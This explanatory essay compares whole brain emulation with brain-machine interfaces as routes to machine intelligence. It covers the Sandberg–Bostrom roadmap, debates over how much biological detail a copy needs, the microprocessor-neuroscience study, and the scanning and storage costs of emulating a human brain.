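# Whole brain emulation and brain-machine interfaces compared as routes to machine intelligence

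## What are the two routes, and what would each have to deliver?

Whole brain emulation and brain-machine interfaces are two proposed ways of getting machine intelligence from the brain. Most artificial intelligence research starts from algorithms that people design and then train on data, whereas these two routes start from nervous tissue, which already produces intelligence. An emulation would be software that does what a particular brain does by reproducing the processes inside it. An interface is a device that leaves the tissue in place and carries signals between it and a machine. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Patients already use interfaces to communicate or to move a robot arm, but the idea that interfaces lead to machine intelligence is about as speculative as emulation.

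### Neurons and what passes between them

A neuron, or nerve cell, takes in signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal down a longer fibre called the axon. The Allen Institute, a research organisation, puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and the fruit fly's at about 140,000.

The signal that runs down the axon is a spike, a voltage pulse lasting about a millisecond. A neuron's spikes are nearly identical, so any information they carry lies in their number and timing.

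A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and a single neuron may have thousands of them.

Plasticity is the capacity of synapses and neurons to change with experience. A synapse can grow stronger or weaker depending on the recent activity of the cells it connects, and over longer periods new synapses form and old ones disappear. Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories and skills largely through these changes.

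A neuron's forward dynamics are the rules by which it turns inputs into output over milliseconds to seconds, while update rules govern how synapses and neurons change with experience over minutes to weeks. A brain model with perfect forward dynamics and no update rules might hold a conversation, but it would keep no lasting memory of it.

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve dead tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. The result resembles a circuit diagram without the component values, because electron microscopy captures very little about the receptors and ion channels that set how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report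 2025*, 2025).

### What counts as an emulation

The standard account of emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an Oxford technical report that lays out a roadmap for the field. In this account, researchers would scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator of an old computer reproduces what the processor and memory do with stored bits but ignores the voltages inside the chips. A simulation, in this usage, only has to get the outward results right.

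Sandberg and Bostrom also give a mathematical version. A system has a state x(t) that evolves as x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and it produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has state X(t), dynamics F and output function G. The second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F = f as well, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra condition excludes a model whose internal dynamics are quite different but whose G is chosen to make the outputs match.

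This standard is too strict for brains if taken literally. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow until the copy no longer matches the original. But brains are already noisy and can think despite the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors must be smaller than the brain's noise, so that the model follows a course the original brain might have taken.

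Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. A longer diary would not solve the problem. Sandberg and Bostrom put a recording of everything a person senses and does in a lifetime at under 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, compared with at least 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic strengths in the brain. The recording would therefore provide at most about two bits per synapse, while identifying the neuron at the other end, out of 86 billion, takes about 36 bits.

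A good simulation might be enough for someone who only wants machine intelligence, and ordinary AI is a bet of that kind. The case for emulation rests on matching the brain's internal workings, because copying the causes of behaviour gives a reason to expect the right behaviour in situations that nobody recorded. Researchers don't yet know what level of detail a model needs, meaning the finest biological feature it must include to behave correctly. The candidates range from wiring alone, through cell types and dendrites, to single molecules.

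The roadmap divides the work into three capabilities: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan to build a model, and running the model. It assumes that nobody needs to understand how the whole brain produces intelligence. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording the activity of living brains, mapping their structure, and running the model with a real or virtual body. They emphasize recording because wiring alone leaves too many of the model's parameters undetermined. Recordings help to determine firing rates and synaptic properties, and the finished model must later be tested against them. This matters for comparing the two routes because many interfaces also record from living tissue.

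As for success, Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of criteria. A parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them are milestones on the way, and none of them is yet an emulation. The ladder then rises through these levels:

- A functional brain emulation shows basic activity typical of the species, such as a recognisable sleeping or waking state.
- A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and the full capacity to learn.
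- An individual brain emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills.
- At the top are an emulation that can fill a human social role, such as a job, one that is conscious, and one that is the same person as the original.

Emulation, as defined here, must reach the individual level. Machine intelligence requires only the human range of behaviour and learning, and enough competence to do human work. The route could deliver this whether or not the emulation is conscious or is the same person as the donor, though both questions matter a great deal for other reasons. A partial emulation, which is a working model of some part or function of a brain, is not on the ladder, although Sandberg and Bostrom count it as a useful milestone.

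Those criteria concern what the model does, and Zanichelli and colleagues add a minimum for what it must contain. They grade models on the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail of each neuron, the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and time resolution. A model that falls below their minimum counts as a simulation, however well it behaves. A model that meets it is still only a candidate emulation, because faithfulness is measured separately, by how well the model's predictions match the biological brain. They call a model "whole brain" only if it has at least 90% of the neurons. A model of a human brain could meet that threshold while missing more than eight billion neurons, so the threshold is a convention and gives little indication of how many neurons a mind can lose.

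### Joining living tissue to a machine

A brain-machine interface, often called a brain-computer interface, reads signals from nervous tissue, writes signals into it, or does both. To read, a device picks up electrical activity, for instance through electrodes next to neurons, and a decoder turns the recorded signals into an intended movement, word or other output. The decoder is an algorithm that engineers usually fit to recorded data. To write, a device may pass a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. The system is a closed loop when the machine's response goes back to the brain while the activity continues, as when a patient steers a cursor by neural activity, sees it drift and corrects it.

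A hybrid system is one whose thinking or control is shared between living neurons and a machine. The term covers rather different things.

**A person with an implanted computer** keeps their whole brain, and the machine adds to it. In the extreme version, more and more of the person's mental life moves to external software, until the brain is no longer essential. Sandberg and Bostrom do not count this as emulation and consider its technical feasibility ill-defined.

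If surgeons replaced a brain's parts one by one, each artificial part would take over the exchanges that the lost tissue had with its neighbours. The first such part would be a neural prosthesis, a device that supports or takes over a damaged part of the nervous system. Once the last living part was gone, the brain would no longer be a hybrid, and it would be an emulation if every replacement had been faithful.

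**Cultured neurons can be wired to a machine.** Researchers grow the neurons in a dish on a grid of electrodes, and a computer sends them signals and reads their spikes. No person is connected to the machine, and the tissue works as a component, much as a chip would.

### Two claims about interfaces

People who call interfaces a route to machine intelligence may mean either of two things. The hybrid claim is that the combined system of brain and machine is itself the intelligent system they want. The learning claim is that researchers can use interfaces to learn how brains compute, by reading from brains, writing into them and replacing pieces of them, and then build an intelligent machine that need not contain living tissue.

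The learning claim and the hybrid claim are easy to confuse. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) combines them in one sentence, recommending "composite systems that rely on biological life for guidance", or for the features that engineers do not yet understand well enough to build. Using biology for guidance is the learning claim. Using it for features nobody understands is the hybrid claim, which is appealing because engineers can build the system before they understand those features. An implant could make its owner far more capable without teaching anyone about intelligence, and an experiment on a rat could reveal an important mechanism without making the rat more intelligent, so evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

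They also need different tests. Suppose a chess player has an implant that connects her to a chess program. For the hybrid claim to succeed, the pair must play better than the same woman reading the program's moves off a screen. Otherwise the program accounts for the performance, and the interface adds nothing a screen could not provide. The pair must also play better than the program alone, or her brain is contributing nothing. Cultured neurons would have to do something that software in their place could not do as well or as cheaply. For either to count as a route to machine intelligence in general, the advantage has to extend well beyond one game.

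The learning claim succeeds if interface work yields a mechanism that researchers can write down, and a machine built on that mechanism then shows the ability in question. It should also be plausible that other kinds of neuroscience would not have found the mechanism just as soon. A working decoder is not enough, because it can predict an intended movement accurately while containing nothing like the process by which the brain forms the intention. That makes it a simulation in the sense above. Researchers could apply what they learn to neuromorphic AI, which uses principles taken from the brain without copying any particular brain, or to emulation, where it could supply the forward dynamics and update rules that a connectome lacks. In the second case, interface work would support emulation rather than compete with it.

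### How the proposals developed

Replacing the brain piece by piece is the older idea. Sandberg and Bostrom tentatively trace it to the British scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined manufactured material gradually taking over the functions of the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec turned it into a surgical procedure in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, a robot surgeon with billions of microscopic fingers exposes a layer of brain cells in an awake patient and monitors their activity. Its computer works out what the cells are doing and sets up a simulation that reproduces it. The surgeon then removes the cells, connects the simulation to the tissue underneath, and goes on to the next layer until the skull is empty.

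This operation belongs to both routes, since it uses an extraordinarily good interface to produce an emulation. Moravec also proposed something closer to the hybrid claim, which was to cut the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain and put a computer in the gap. The computer would learn the nerves' code and later insert ideas of its own.

In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) gave as his motive that people should keep up with their machines and not merely watch them. He also estimated the computing power required. The retina sends about a million results down the optic nerve ten times a second, and computer-vision programs of the day needed at least 100 instructions for each result, which makes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000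 as a compromise and arrived at 10 trillion instructions per second. But the vision programs computed the retina's outputs by their own methods, so the figure is for a simulation, and an emulation that has to follow every neuron could need far more computing power.

In 1993, Vinge discussed the other route, listing computer networks, intimate human-computer interfaces and biological enhancement alongside AI as ways to reach superhuman intelligence. He called improving people's access to information and to each other "intelligence amplification", and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI because humans already have evolution's solutions to the hardest problems. Most of his examples need no surgery. He already counted a scientist using a good workstation as intelligence amplification, which is one reason the test has to include the chess player's screen.

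He was more guarded about direct links into the brain. A slow link seemed feasible to him even if the electrodes missed their exact targets, because the brain can learn to use it, and 100 bits per second would help stroke patients greatly. Tapping the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a fast channel to those the brain already has would be harder still. A fast link would therefore require the understanding that, under the hybrid claim, engineers could postpone.

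The 2008 roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It moved the discussion of emulation from thought experiments to scanning resolutions and computer requirements, and it gave interfaces a minor part. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that gradual replacement would come first, because the equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain while connecting with it seamlessly, and anyone who had such equipment could more easily take a brain apart and scan it. They did make a modest form of the learning claim, since they expected even partial interfaces to produce useful data on normal brain function that could serve as a benchmark for developing emulations.

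Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, names five paths to an intellect far beyond the human level: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, the enhancement of biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. He thought incremental progress could produce the technologies for emulation by very roughly the middle of the century. He judged interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because, as *SRG 4* reports, the brain's existing channels are hard to compete with. That judgement concerns the hybrid claim, that implants could make their owners cleverer, and leaves the learning claim largely unaffected.

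By then, work on each route had proved somewhat useful to the other. Emulation needs measurements from living neurons, which interfaces could provide, and fast interfaces need knowledge of the circuits they connect to, which emulation research could provide. These needs don't show that either route requires the other, since microscopes and animal experiments might supply the same information. Which route is more feasible, and does either need the other?

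## Can a brain be copied before anyone understands intelligence?

Emulation appeals to people largely because it seems to let them skip the hardest part of the problem. Nobody knows how a brain produces intelligence, but a monk can copy a manuscript in a language he can't read. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the goal as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". The monk still has to know that the letters matter and the stains on the parchment don't. Most of the dispute over emulation is about which features of a brain matter, and how anyone would find out.

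### The argument

The case for copying without understanding has four premises:

1. What a brain does follows from its parts, the connections between them, the state they are in and the signals that reach them.
2. Some level of detail is fine enough. A model that is right down to that level can ignore or average whatever lies beneath.
3. Researchers can learn how the parts at that level work by studying them locally, one kind of cell or synapse at a time, without knowing what the whole is doing.
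4. A scan can show which parts a particular brain has, how they connect and how each one is set.

If all four premises hold, a computer that runs the models of the parts, with the connections and settings from the scan, should do what the brain would have done. The argument doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence. The first premise is little more than the claim that the brain is a physical system, and most critics accept it, at least for the sake of argument. People disagree about the other three.

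Sandberg and Bostrom list much the same assumptions in their roadmap. One, "scale separation", is that some level is fine enough. Another, "component tractability", is that researchers can model the parts at that level. They set out eleven levels, each including more biology than the one before, but don't claim to know which is fine enough.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level functions, as in conventional AI |
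| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3. Analog network population model | Groups of neurons and their average activity |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the different parts of each cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
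| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes |
| 8. States of protein complexes | The condition of the molecular machines that proteins form |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those machines are |
| 10. Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum effects in and between molecules |

Participants in the 2007 workshop mostly expected an emulation to need a level of detail between levels 4 and 6. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that running a human brain would take about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second as a spiking network, 10<sup>22</sup> with electrophysiology, and 10<sup>43</sup> if the model has to follow single molecules. The level also determines what a scan must capture, since an image of the wiring doesn't show the chemical concentrations needed at level 6.

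The economist Robin Hanson illustrates the argument with the problem of running an old program on a new computer. In an interview that Horgan published as *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson describes two solutions. A programmer could watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same things. Or she could write an emulator of the old computer and run the program on it unchanged, which would require her to understand the old computer but not how the program works. In Hanson's comparison, the brain is the old computer and the mind is the program. He thinks emulating a brain will require cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a signal-processing model for every kind of brain cell, and he expects all three within roughly a century.

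### Which details can a model leave out?

Engineers build a digital computer to a specification that lists the operations it must perform, so anyone copying the machine already knows what the copy must do. Someone writing a Nintendo emulator, an example from the Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5*, can ignore the quality of the original silicon. An essay in The New Atlantis describes computers as stacks of layers, in which each layer runs on the one below it but would work just as well on a different one.

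Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, argues against Hanson that emulators work only because of written specifications of the systems they copy. Nobody wrote one for the brain. A modeller therefore has to guess which features matter, as weather modellers do, and Lee expects small errors in the model neurons to compound until the whole model goes wrong.

The comparison with weather is the weaker half of this objection. Long-range forecasts fail because forecasters try to predict one particular future, but an emulation only has to follow a course the original brain might have taken. A good weather model keeps producing plausible weather long after its forecast has gone wrong, and plausible thought would be enough for machine intelligence. Errors would still ruin the emulation if they pushed it out of the healthy range, into something like a permanent seizure. The missing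 specification remains a problem either way.

Hanson (2011), in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, replies that natural selection shaped the brain much as a designer would have. A brain's function is to turn certain inputs into useful outputs. Like any physical device, it can vary in vastly more ways than the few that carry its signals, and it would work badly if the other variation easily affected those signals. Selection should therefore have isolated the signals from nearly everything else, so someone who models the signals, and what each part does to them, can leave out the rest. No such process has shaped the weather, which has no function.

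As evidence, Hanson cites the 200,000 people who hear with artificial ears, which don't reproduce the physics of the ear in detail. He also notes that people can take moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters and still do most of what their jobs require. Both examples are weaker than they look. The engineers who designed the implants knew what an ear is for, and a living brain learned to use the signals. The drugs show that a complete brain can cope with a chemical disturbance, but a model built without the chemistry might not work at all.

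Selection also doesn't always isolate signals neatly. In the 1990s the engineer Adrian Thompson used artificial selection to configure a programmable chip to tell two tones apart. The winning circuit relied on physical quirks of that chip, including cells with no wired path to the output, and a copy of the wiring diagram would have missed them. Hanson could answer that Thompson's circuit evolved on a single chip, whereas every human brain grows anew in a different body, so a design that depended on quirks would soon die out. That seems right, and it is a reason to expect that some level of detail is enough, but it doesn't show which level.

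In a response that Hanson added to his post, Lee objected that Hanson had changed his claim, because anyone who can identify the brain's signals already understands in some detail how the brain works. Lee also compared emulating a brain with predicting how proteins fold, which looked intractable in 2011 even though biologists knew a great deal about proteins. The comparison is weaker now that AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the folded shapes of most proteins well. But AlphaFold learned from known structures and doesn't follow the atoms as they move, so it is closer to a simulation than to an emulation.

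### How far down does the mind go?

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks the right level may lie well below the wiring. Mandelbaum (2022) points out in *Everything and More* that a connectome leaves out neuromodulators, the many chemicals, including dopamine and serotonin, that change how neurons respond. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and every synapse. They can silence a whole circuit or make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. Hormones from outside the brain matter too, and a sedative can calm a person quickly, probably without altering any connections. Two brains with identical wiring could therefore differ a good deal in mood, energy and motivation.

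Hanson and Mandelbaum both argue from the effects of drugs but draw opposite conclusions. They can both be right, because they want different things from a copy. Hanson wants an emulation that can do a job, so one that functions like a mildly drugged worker would be good enough. Mandelbaum also cares whether the copy would keep the donor's character and experience.

Mandelbaum then turns to consciousness. Some theories define a conscious state by what it does. On the global workspace theory, for instance, a state is conscious when it is available to many other mental processes, such as reasoning and speech, so a program with the right internal causes and effects would be conscious. On the biological theory, which he takes from the philosopher Ned Block, consciousness depends on the particular machinery of living brains. Without claiming that this theory is true, he argues that its opponents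 may have to become "subneural functionalists", who hold that the functions that matter are below the level of the neuron, perhaps in its biochemistry. Emulation would still be possible in principle, but builders would have to know and scan far more than the wiring. He thinks that if they needed every molecule, the project would be unfeasible even in the medium to long term.

Mandelbaum doubts that a copy without consciousness would even be intelligent, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and a billion emulations that want nothing would solve no problems. This argument is hard to accept. A model that reproduces everything dopamine does to the firing and learning of neurons will set to work whenever its donor would have, whatever it feels. If it just sits there, its builders have left out something that affects behaviour. For machine intelligence, then, modelling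 the neuromodulators correctly matters much more than having the right theory of consciousness.

Supporters of whole brain emulation had already considered detail beyond the connectome, which Mandelbaum argues is not enough. Sandberg and Bostrom include ion channels and their modulation at level 5 and chemical concentrations at level 6, and the range of levels their workshop favoured included detail finer than the wiring.

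### Learning the parts without knowing their purpose

If the right level is somewhere around electrophysiology, researchers must find out how every kind of part behaves. According to Hanson's argument, they can do this locally. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, thinks they can't. He imagines two programs that someone might write from a brain scan. The first is like a parts list, with billions of entries stating, for example, that neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse. The second looks like complicated machine-learning software, with readable names such as "value function", and takes only its learned contents from the scan. Byrnes is pessimistic about producing the first kind, which Hanson's argument implies is possible. He quotes *The Age of Em*, in which Hanson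 allows up to a millennium for researchers to understand how brain cells process signals.

His first example is the release of milk. While young are suckling, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, fire together in bursts every few minutes, and each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. The physiologist Gareth Leng and others spent decades working out how the cells synchronise. No synapses or electrical junctions linked them, so a standard model had no mechanism for synchronising them. The cells turned out to release oxytocin from their dendrites, which textbooks describe as inputs, and chemicals spread from there through the surrounding tissue. A 2008 computational model finally reproduced the bursts.

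Leng at least knew what his model had to produce. A team working through thousands of cell types, without knowing that these cells burst together, could have built a model in which they never did and marked the cell type as finished.

Neurons are also hard to model because some of their processes take hours. People and other animals that feel sick a few hours after eating something learn to avoid it, but they don't if the sickness follows within minutes. Byrnes cites work on the insular cortex, where a new taste starts two molecular processes within about half an hour, one of which unwinds after three hours and the other after eight. Researchers who tested these neurons for a few seconds at a time might find that the same input gave different outputs on different days for no apparent reason. Some receptors open an ion channel at once, which is easy to model, but many others start a chain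 of reactions inside the cell that may change its genes' activity or its rules for learning over almost any length of time.

Byrnes doubts one possible defense of the parts list, that the brain has a limited number of kinds of part but endlessly varied circuits. The thalamus, for example, has a junction of three neurons instead of the usual two, and one of the three sends its output through its dendrites. He suspects that there are many more such oddities. He also estimates that there are at most a few thousand distinct functional circuits, because some 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the brain and build the rest of the body as well. These numbers are guesses, and the same genes also limit the variety of parts, but they remove one simple reason for thinking that learning the parts is the smaller job.

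The more serious difficulty is correcting a finished model that behaves wrongly. In the brain's daily clock, for example, even the supporting cells called astrocytes have genes whose activity rises and falls over the day. A researcher who knows that the circuit keeps time can ask whether the model needs those genes, and may be able to replace them with a simple oscillator. Without that knowledge, the researcher has a model that doesn't match the data and a very long list of possible causes to check.

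These examples weaken the idea that researchers can learn the parts in isolation, but none of them shows that anyone needs a theory of intelligence. The oxytocin researchers lacked a fact about a component, and once they had it, a model made of parts worked. They found it because the circuit did something that their existing account of the parts couldn't explain, which suggests that people may not recognise a component's important properties until they see what the circuit does. Byrnes also acknowledges limits to his evidence. He thinks, for instance, that changes in gene activity play only a minor part in human learning, though modellers can't safely ignore them. Two of his eight examples, the milk release and the daily clock, come from the hypothalamus, which has many small special-purpose circuits and may be harder to model than the cortex.

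One reader of the post suggested training an artificial network on detailed recordings of a mouse's senses, movements and surroundings until it behaved like the mouse. This would avoid the need for cell models, but the network would be a simulation, with the same weakness as a language model trained on a diary.

Byrnes doubts that a brain will be copied before anyone understands intelligence, but he hopes he is wrong because he worries about the safety of advanced AI. He thinks a copy of one smart, kind person would be fairly safe if nobody could read it and tampering broke it. But people who had reverse-engineered the brain could also build altered minds, with ten times as many cortical neurons and whatever drives they chose.

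### A chip that people copied and neuroscientists could not explain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine whose workings were already understood, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had already photographed the chip's exposed silicon through a microscope, traced 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulator. Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulator, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated them as the chip's behaviours.

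Jonas and Kording first disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brains by looking at the effects of damage. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, in 1,560 no game would start, and 186 transistors were needed for only one game. Calling some of these the *Donkey Kong* transistors would be misleading, because they do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that only one of the three games happened to depend on. Next, Jonas and Kording looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They found several, but none had a direct role in setting it. The chip's activity, averaged over small areas, also showed rhythms much like a brain's, but these too were by-products.

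The most ambitious analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. That is a real discovery, but it is far from explaining how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which a student of electrical engineering knows.

The paper is a warning to neuroscience, but the important fact for emulation is that Jonas and Kording had a working copy of the chip before they began. To make it, the Visual6502 team needed the wiring and the rule by which a transistor turns its input into output, but not the kind of analysis that failed. Copying the chip therefore worked even though the standard methods of explanation didn't, as we would expect from Hanson's argument.

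This is a favourable case, though. The traced transistors are all of one physical type, with three terminals, and follow a rule that engineers already knew, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a great variety of proteins at each synapse. The microscope also missed 1,018 transistors of another sort, which the team inferred from the circuit's layout using some knowledge of how such circuits work. This is a small example of how, as Byrnes describes, people use their understanding of a circuit to repair a gap in the scan. The team also knew what the games should look like, so they could tell whether the copy worked.

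The games came as separate files, but in the brain "the software is the hardware", as the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski put it in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. This difference also bears on Hanson's comparison, because learning changes the circuits themselves and leaves no separate program to carry over unchanged to a new machine. A brain scan would have to recover a lifetime of memories from the same tissue that does the computing. If it did, the builders would get both machine and program, so this doesn't rule out emulation. But a scan detailed enough to capture the typical human circuit might still be far too coarse to copy a particular person.

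Sejnowski disputed the claim about neuroscience, calling the comparison between brain and chip misleading. He argued that brains are variable, full of redundancy and very different in origin from chips, so there is no reason to expect the same methods to suit both. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic, and told Science News that it isn't clear that current methods would ever explain how the brain computes. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising too freely. They recorded only ten seconds of each game, and they think they would have learned more from experiments that isolated a single operation, such as addition. Their failure is decent evidence that having a lot of data isn't enough to explain how a system works, but it does little to show that nobody will ever understand a brain.

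### Three kinds of understanding

People in this debate use the word "understanding" for at least three things. Understanding the components means knowing the forward dynamics and update rules of each kind of neuron and synapse. Understanding a circuit means knowing what job a group of cells does and how they do it, such as timing the release of milk or, on the chip, adding numbers. Understanding intelligence means knowing why such circuits together can learn a language or prove a theorem, well enough to build a machine that does the same from very different parts.

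Emulation requires understanding every kind of component that matters. Hanson said as much when he told Horgan that engineers need only know how each type of cell processes signals, but learning that would take an enormous amount of neuroscience. Lee's charge that Hanson had changed his position makes sense if Lee took the original claim to mean that a scan would make this work unnecessary too.

But copying a brain doesn't seem to require a theory of intelligence. None of the objections from Lee, Byrnes or Mandelbaum depends on our lacking one. The people who copied the 6502 processor could have run a chess program on their copy without knowing how to play chess.

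A builder could ignore what the brain's circuits are for if the component models and the scan were perfect, but they will have errors that somebody has to notice and correct. Recordings of a living brain can help, because a mismatch between model and recording reveals an error even when nobody knows the circuit's purpose. Knowing the purpose helps find the cause. So emulation probably needs some understanding of circuits, in proportion to how much the component models leave out. Byrnes expects it to need much more. His readable program would contain the brain's learning algorithms in a form that people could follow, and would come close to being a theory of intelligence. If he is right, emulation loses its main attraction, which is that it might work without such a theory.

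### Settling the level of detail by trial

Researchers could look for the right level of biological detail without relying on any theory. They could build a coarse model of a small animal, compare it with the real one, and add detail until the two match. This would show whether spikes and wiring are enough or whether the model must also include neuromodulators.

In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), Koene, a neuroscientist who works on emulation, argues that the 2008 report was not a roadmap, because it deals almost exclusively with collecting structural data. It contains little about system identification, which means working out a model of an unknown system from its inputs and outputs. He considers this fundamental to the question of how much detail an emulation needs.

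Researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute disagree about how much detail a brain model needs. In the institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026), the doctoral student Jeffrey Brown reports that some of his colleagues think recordings of brain activity will suffice, while others insist on accurate biophysics, and that there is no consensus on what "good enough" means. Catherine Liang, also a doctoral student, calls the level of detail an open question. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could upload a mind, given what researchers know now, but he doesn't rule it out.

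Davy Deng, another student, proposes the trial. Scientists have had the worm's wiring for decades and still can't emulate its brain activity, so he infers that wiring alone isn't enough. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and images of activity throughout the worm's body while it behaves, and to use the combination as the "ground truth" for a model. Something similar may be possible in larger brains. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) discusses a plan to swell brain tissue and label its receptors with combinations of fluorescent tags, so that one scan would show chemistry as well as wiring. According to the discussion, if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that the tags can't distinguish enough proteins.

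Trials in small animals are the best answer anyone has given Byrnes, because they let researchers take many measurements of what a circuit does instead of having to know what it is for. The trials may be slow. Byrnes quotes a passage, which he says he hasn't checked, about the thirty or so neurons that drive rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. Researchers have had the wiring diagram, and have recorded from and modelled the cells, for decades without fully explaining how the rhythms arise. Trials can also mislead, because a model with enough adjustable settings may match every behaviour it was fitted to and still be wrong about the next one. Researchers would therefore have to test the model on behaviours held back from the fitting, and check that silencing a model neuron has the same effect as silencing the real one.

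Ila Fiete, who studies brain circuits at the McGovern Institute, is more hopeful and thinks early studies based on connectomes show promise. These studies infer what individual neurons do by combining a circuit's wiring with machine learning and existing knowledge of what the circuit does. That knowledge doesn't exist for most of the brain, and she thinks the challenge is to show that the method works there too.

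Even a completely successful emulation of a worm's brain would show only how much detail is needed to emulate worms. Most of a worm's neurons signal with graded voltages rather than the spikes that human neurons fire, and a human brain may depend on features that a worm lacks. Researchers would have to repeat the work in a fly, then a mouse, then an animal closer to humans. At each step, they would have to characterise more kinds of cell and could record a smaller share of the brain at once.

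## How close is anyone to emulating a human brain?

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The largest piece mapped down to its synapses so far is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole brain. When the team released the map, they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Research on small animals is further along. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the worm and the fruit fly, and models of both animals reproduce a few behaviours, but none of those models learns from experience.

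Emulating a brain requires preserving it, slicing or expanding it, imaging it, tracing its cells, giving the cells forward dynamics and update rules, running the model, and checking it against living brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page overview from the team behind the 2025 report, identifies a shortage of experimental data as the main difficulty, rather than hardware or algorithms. That seems right for the worm and the fly, but for a human brain the cost of scanning is also a serious barrier.

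### From tissue to a wiring diagram

Preserving the tissue ends all activity, so any recordings from that brain have to come first. The usual chemicals work for small brains and for small pieces of large ones. Surgeons removed the human cubic millimetre, for example, from a patient during epilepsy surgery. A whole brain would have to come from a donor, and the chemicals would have to get through about 1.3 kilograms of tissue before it decayed. If the model turned out to need a molecule that the process had washed away, researchers could not recover it from that brain.

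The standard next step is to slice the brain and image the slices with electron microscopes. Following the thinnest fibres requires a resolution of about 10 to 20 nanometres. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) cites an estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has some 2,700 times the volume, so at the same speed it would take about 55,000 microscopes five years.

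Alternatively, researchers can enlarge the tissue. In expansion microscopy, they soak it in a gel that swells up to about twentyfold, making synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. Fluorescent labels can then add chemical information that is mostly missing from electron microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 project that used this method to image about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace every neuron. At that rate, one microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain. A faster design called ExA-SPIM gathers data more than fifty times as quickly, but so far its resolution is much too coarse for tracing. A microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and the mouse project's resolution could reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. An ExA-SPIM costs $175,000 to $250,000, so at that price the roughly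 16,000 microscopes needed to finish in a year would cost $3 to $4 billion.

The images would also need an enormous amount of storage. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that images of a whole human brain would take up 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The full report's estimate is twice as large because it assumes two bytes for each point in the image instead of one. One recent compression method shrinks electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 and still lets neurons be traced accurately.

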